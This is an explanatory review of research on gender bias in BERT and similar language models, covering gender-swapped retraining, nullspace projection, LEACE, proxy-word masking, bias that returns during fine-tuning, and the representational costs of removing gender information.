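Bartl and colleagues measured BERT's associations between gender and 60 occupations, then tried to weaken them. They used a program to swap the gender of every pronoun, first name and other word for a person in 4,454 Wikipedia passages. They then trained BERT on the swapped passages three times over, using its original task of filling in missing words, and measured the associations again.

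| Jobs | Female words: before | After | Male words: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mostly women | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 |

After the retraining, naming a job that mostly men do multiplied the ratio of male to female probability by only 1.1, down from about 2.7. The link between women and the jobs they mostly do was more persistent. Naming one of these jobs still cut the ratio by about 40%, and male words still had negative scores, which means that naming the job made them less likely.

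Female words now had positive scores in all three groups, and BERT slightly favoured them even for balanced jobs. Bartl and colleagues suggest that the swapped text may have contained a few more female words and names than male ones. BERT may partly have learned to predict female words whenever a sentence names a job, which is different from unlearning a stereotype. The original passages were also balanced between women and men, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of swapping from the effect of extra training on balanced text.

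In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) got a stronger result. They collected news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, added a copy of each with the pronoun swapped, and trained BERT for 200 passes through the set. They scored bias as the average absolute base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities, so a score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other. For the smaller BERT, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, which means the likelier pronoun went from typically about 2.4 times as likely as the other to about 1.06 times.

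The training sentences covered the same 60 occupations as the test, so the result shows that BERT can learn to treat "he" and "she" equally for jobs it was trained on. It's unclear how far this extends to other jobs. The researchers also didn't check whether any decision became fairer. The only task they tested was classifying film reviews, where accuracy stayed at about 92%.

That accuracy test may also miss much of the loss in performance from debiasing. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models in Downstream Tasks*, point out that standard tests may contain little text with gendered or stereotyped words, where debiasing should matter most. When they tested models on examples with such words, they found that the standard tests consistently understated the effect of debiasing on performance.

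### Nullspace projection

The second family of methods leaves BERT's parameters alone and edits its embeddings. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used version called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings. Its weights w give a gender direction.
2. Remove that direction from every embedding x, so that the classifier's score for it becomes zero.
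3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier can beat guessing, then retrain the final layer that does the actual task.

The second step uses this formula:

new x = x − (⟨w, x⟩ / ⟨w, w⟩) w

In the earlier example with two numbers per word, "father" was at (1, 1), "uncle" at (2, 0), "mother" at (−1, −1), "aunt" at (−2, 0), and w was (1, 1). The first round moves "father" and "mother" to the same point, (0, 0). But "uncle" lands on (1, −1) and "aunt" on (−1, 1), so a second classifier can still distinguish them. A second round moves all four words to (0, 0), which removes gender along with every other difference between them. Real embeddings have many more numbers per word, but each round still deletes a direction that may carry other information.

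Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on fixed BERT embeddings of the occupation biographies. They ran 300 rounds, each time training the gender classifier on biographies from a single occupation. Otherwise, they might have hidden gender in the dataset as a whole but left it easy to detect within an occupation, such as nursing.

The root mean square of the true positive rate gaps across occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, or about 5,600 more mistakes on the 98,344 test biographies.

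### LEACE

Deleting hundreds of directions is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proved that linear classifiers can get no lower a penalty on the usual training measures than they would by ignoring the embeddings if and only if the average male and female embeddings are equal. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average embedding, so if the two averages are equal, both groups get the same average score.

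This makes it possible to calculate the edit directly, without training any classifiers. For two groups, the method's formula reduces to:

new x = x − (⟨v, x − m⟩ / ⟨v, d⟩) d

Here m is the overall average, d is the male average minus the female average, and v is d adjusted for how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. Among edits of this kind that make the male and female averages equal, this one changes the embeddings least.

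In the example, the male average is (1.5, 0.5) and the female average is (−1.5, −0.5), so d is (3, 1), and v is (1, 1). The formula subtracts each group's average from its members. This moves "father" and "aunt" to (−0.5, 0.5), and "uncle" and "mother" to (0.5, −0.5). The positions no longer reveal gender, but they still distinguish the two pairs of words.

LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 on biographies with fixed BERT embeddings, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

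A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for all women and all men, while the gap is between women and men in the same occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes hiding gender overall from hiding it within each category of a task. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for male surgeons and female nurses, and −1 for female surgeons and male nurses. If the four groups are equally large, the averages for women and men are both zero, but the number still perfectly separates female surgeons from male ones.

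### What a smaller gap proves

These results suggest that an occupation classifier built on fixed BERT embeddings uses gender information, but they don't show that it uses BERT's stereotypes. The deleted information includes whether a biography says "she", and the classifier could have learned from the biographies that surgeons are rarely called "she".

Even the first conclusion needs a control, because almost any damage to a model changes its behaviour. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on the biographies and compared several kinds of removal, including hiding words at random.

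| Change | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 0.145 |
| Nullspace projection | 85.0% | 0.113 |
| 30% of words hidden at random | 85.4% | 0.110 |
| Gendered words hidden | 85.9% | 0.103 |
| Gendered words and their proxies hidden | 84.4% | 0.088 |

Hiding words at random narrowed the gap about as much as nullspace projection did. So a narrower gap after projection isn't enough to show that gender caused the original one, at least in a fine-tuned model. Panda and colleagues also hid proxies for gender, which they identified as words that appear in the same biographies or sentences as "he" or "she" more often than chance would predict. This narrowed the gap clearly more than hiding random words did. For the occupation "model", the gap between women and men fell from about 36 percentage points to 12.

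The choice of method can also change the answer to a causal question. The *LEACE* paper reports an experiment that deleted information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one BERT layer at a time. Nullspace projection damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE damaged them most at layer 11. Nullspace projection had removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, which means much of the damage at layer 6 may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

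### Gender that survives removal

Before these methods existed, debiasing usually meant deleting one hand-picked gender direction. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this leaves much of the gender information in older, fixed word embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female before debiasing, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict which way the rest had leaned. It was right 98.3% of the time with the original embeddings and 88.9% with the debiased ones. With embeddings that another team had trained to keep gender in a single removable number, it was right 96.5% of the time.

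Deleting the gender direction moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg argue that these links between stereotyped words are the main danger. A CV classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to mark down CVs that contain one such word, and then also mark down CVs that contain words with similar embeddings, without using any explicitly gendered term.

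Nullspace projection is more thorough, but it blocks only linear classifiers. On another set of fixed word embeddings, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender from 100% to 49.3%, while a small neural network still reached 85%. This limitation matters less when the edited embeddings go straight into a linear classifier, as in the biography experiments, than when a developer removes gender earlier and the rest of a neural network processes the result.

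### Bias that returns during fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues found that debiasing RoBERTa once, before fine-tuning, barely changed the gaps. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested this approach more widely, applying three debiasing methods to seven models, including four versions of BERT. One method trained on gender-swapped text, another removed gender from the hidden layers, and the third randomly switched off more of the network during training.

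Kaneko and colleagues compared the models' scores on stereotype tests with their bias in three tasks, including occupation classification, and found only weak correlations. The debiased models gradually picked up bias again during fine-tuning. Some of it came from associations in the task's texts and some from the labels, which can contain people's biased judgements. They conclude that developers shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model from its stereotype scores alone.

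Developers can instead debias the data for the task, but this may reduce bias only superficially. For *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov fine-tuned RoBERTa on several versions of the biographies. They measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from the embeddings and ran a version of the cosine test. The last two columns give the correlation across occupations between the gap and the share of women, before and after they retrained only the final layer.

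| Fine-tuning data | Ease of extracting gender | Cosine test | Correlation | After retraining final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies greatly reduced the correlation, but retraining the final layer brought most of it back. The embeddings had kept nearly all of their gender information, and the original final layer had used less of it. The cosine test did not reveal this because it barely distinguished any of these models. Removing gendered words left much less gender information in the embeddings but almost the same correlation. Gender information in a model is therefore a poor guide to how unequal its decisions are now, though it may help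 predict whether inequality could return.

The most durable improvement came on the pronoun task, where Orgad and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the training examples. The F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.6 points to 2.3. After they retrained the final layer, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the ordinary model. Swapping seems to help more when it is applied to the task's own training examples.

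### Balancing instead of deleting

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* reports a more favourable result for debiasing before fine-tuning, in three text-generating models. The researchers asked questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training a model only to avoid the stereotyped answer could overcorrect. In Gemma, the probability of that answer fell from 0.81 to almost zero. So the researchers added a penalty for any difference between the two answers' probabilities. In Llama, the average difference fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

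They then fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal details that included sex. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across three measures, but most of the improvements were small. Llama originally predicted a high income for men at a rate 30.8 percentage points higher than for women, and removing about 90% of the measured stereotype reduced this gap to 30.3 points. On the small credit dataset, the corresponding gap for Llama rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

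The overall pattern was statistically significant for two of the three measures, but the test counted how often fairness improved, not by how much. Combining the method with gender-swapped copies of the task data produced significant improvements on all three. These results are some evidence that debiasing a model beforehand can make its decisions fairer, but they also suggest the stereotypes accounted for only a small part of the inequality.

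### The costs of removal

Removing gender most clearly reduces representational harm when people see the words that BERT predicts. If a writing tool suggests pronouns, retraining BERT on text with the gendered words swapped could stop the tool from always suggesting "he" for an engineer. The same retraining may do nothing for a woman whose job application is screened by a fine-tuned version of BERT, because the model can learn new gender associations from past hiring decisions.

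Deleting gender can also create representational harms. BERT needs some gender information to link "she" to someone's sister, and the same components may carry both this information and the stereotypes. If a tool hides every word associated with women in a CV, maternity leave may become an unexplained gap, and leading a society for women engineers may no longer count as evidence of leadership. This is close to alienation, one of the representational harms that Blodgett lists.

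These methods do little for people who are neither women nor men. Swapping "he" and "she" gives BERT more training examples in which everyone is one or the other. The deletion experiments label every biography as male or female, and equalising the averages for these two groups does not ensure that a classifier recognises a surgeon who uses "they" as a surgeon.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement for women. If a classifier recognises 70% of male surgeons and 54% of female ones, it can close the gap by recognising more of the women or fewer of the men. Nullspace projection made the biography classifier less accurate overall, so some of the narrowing could have come from new errors on men's biographies. To find out, an employer would need the recognition rate for each group before and after the change. That requires a separate record of applicants' gender, even if the model isn't given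 it.
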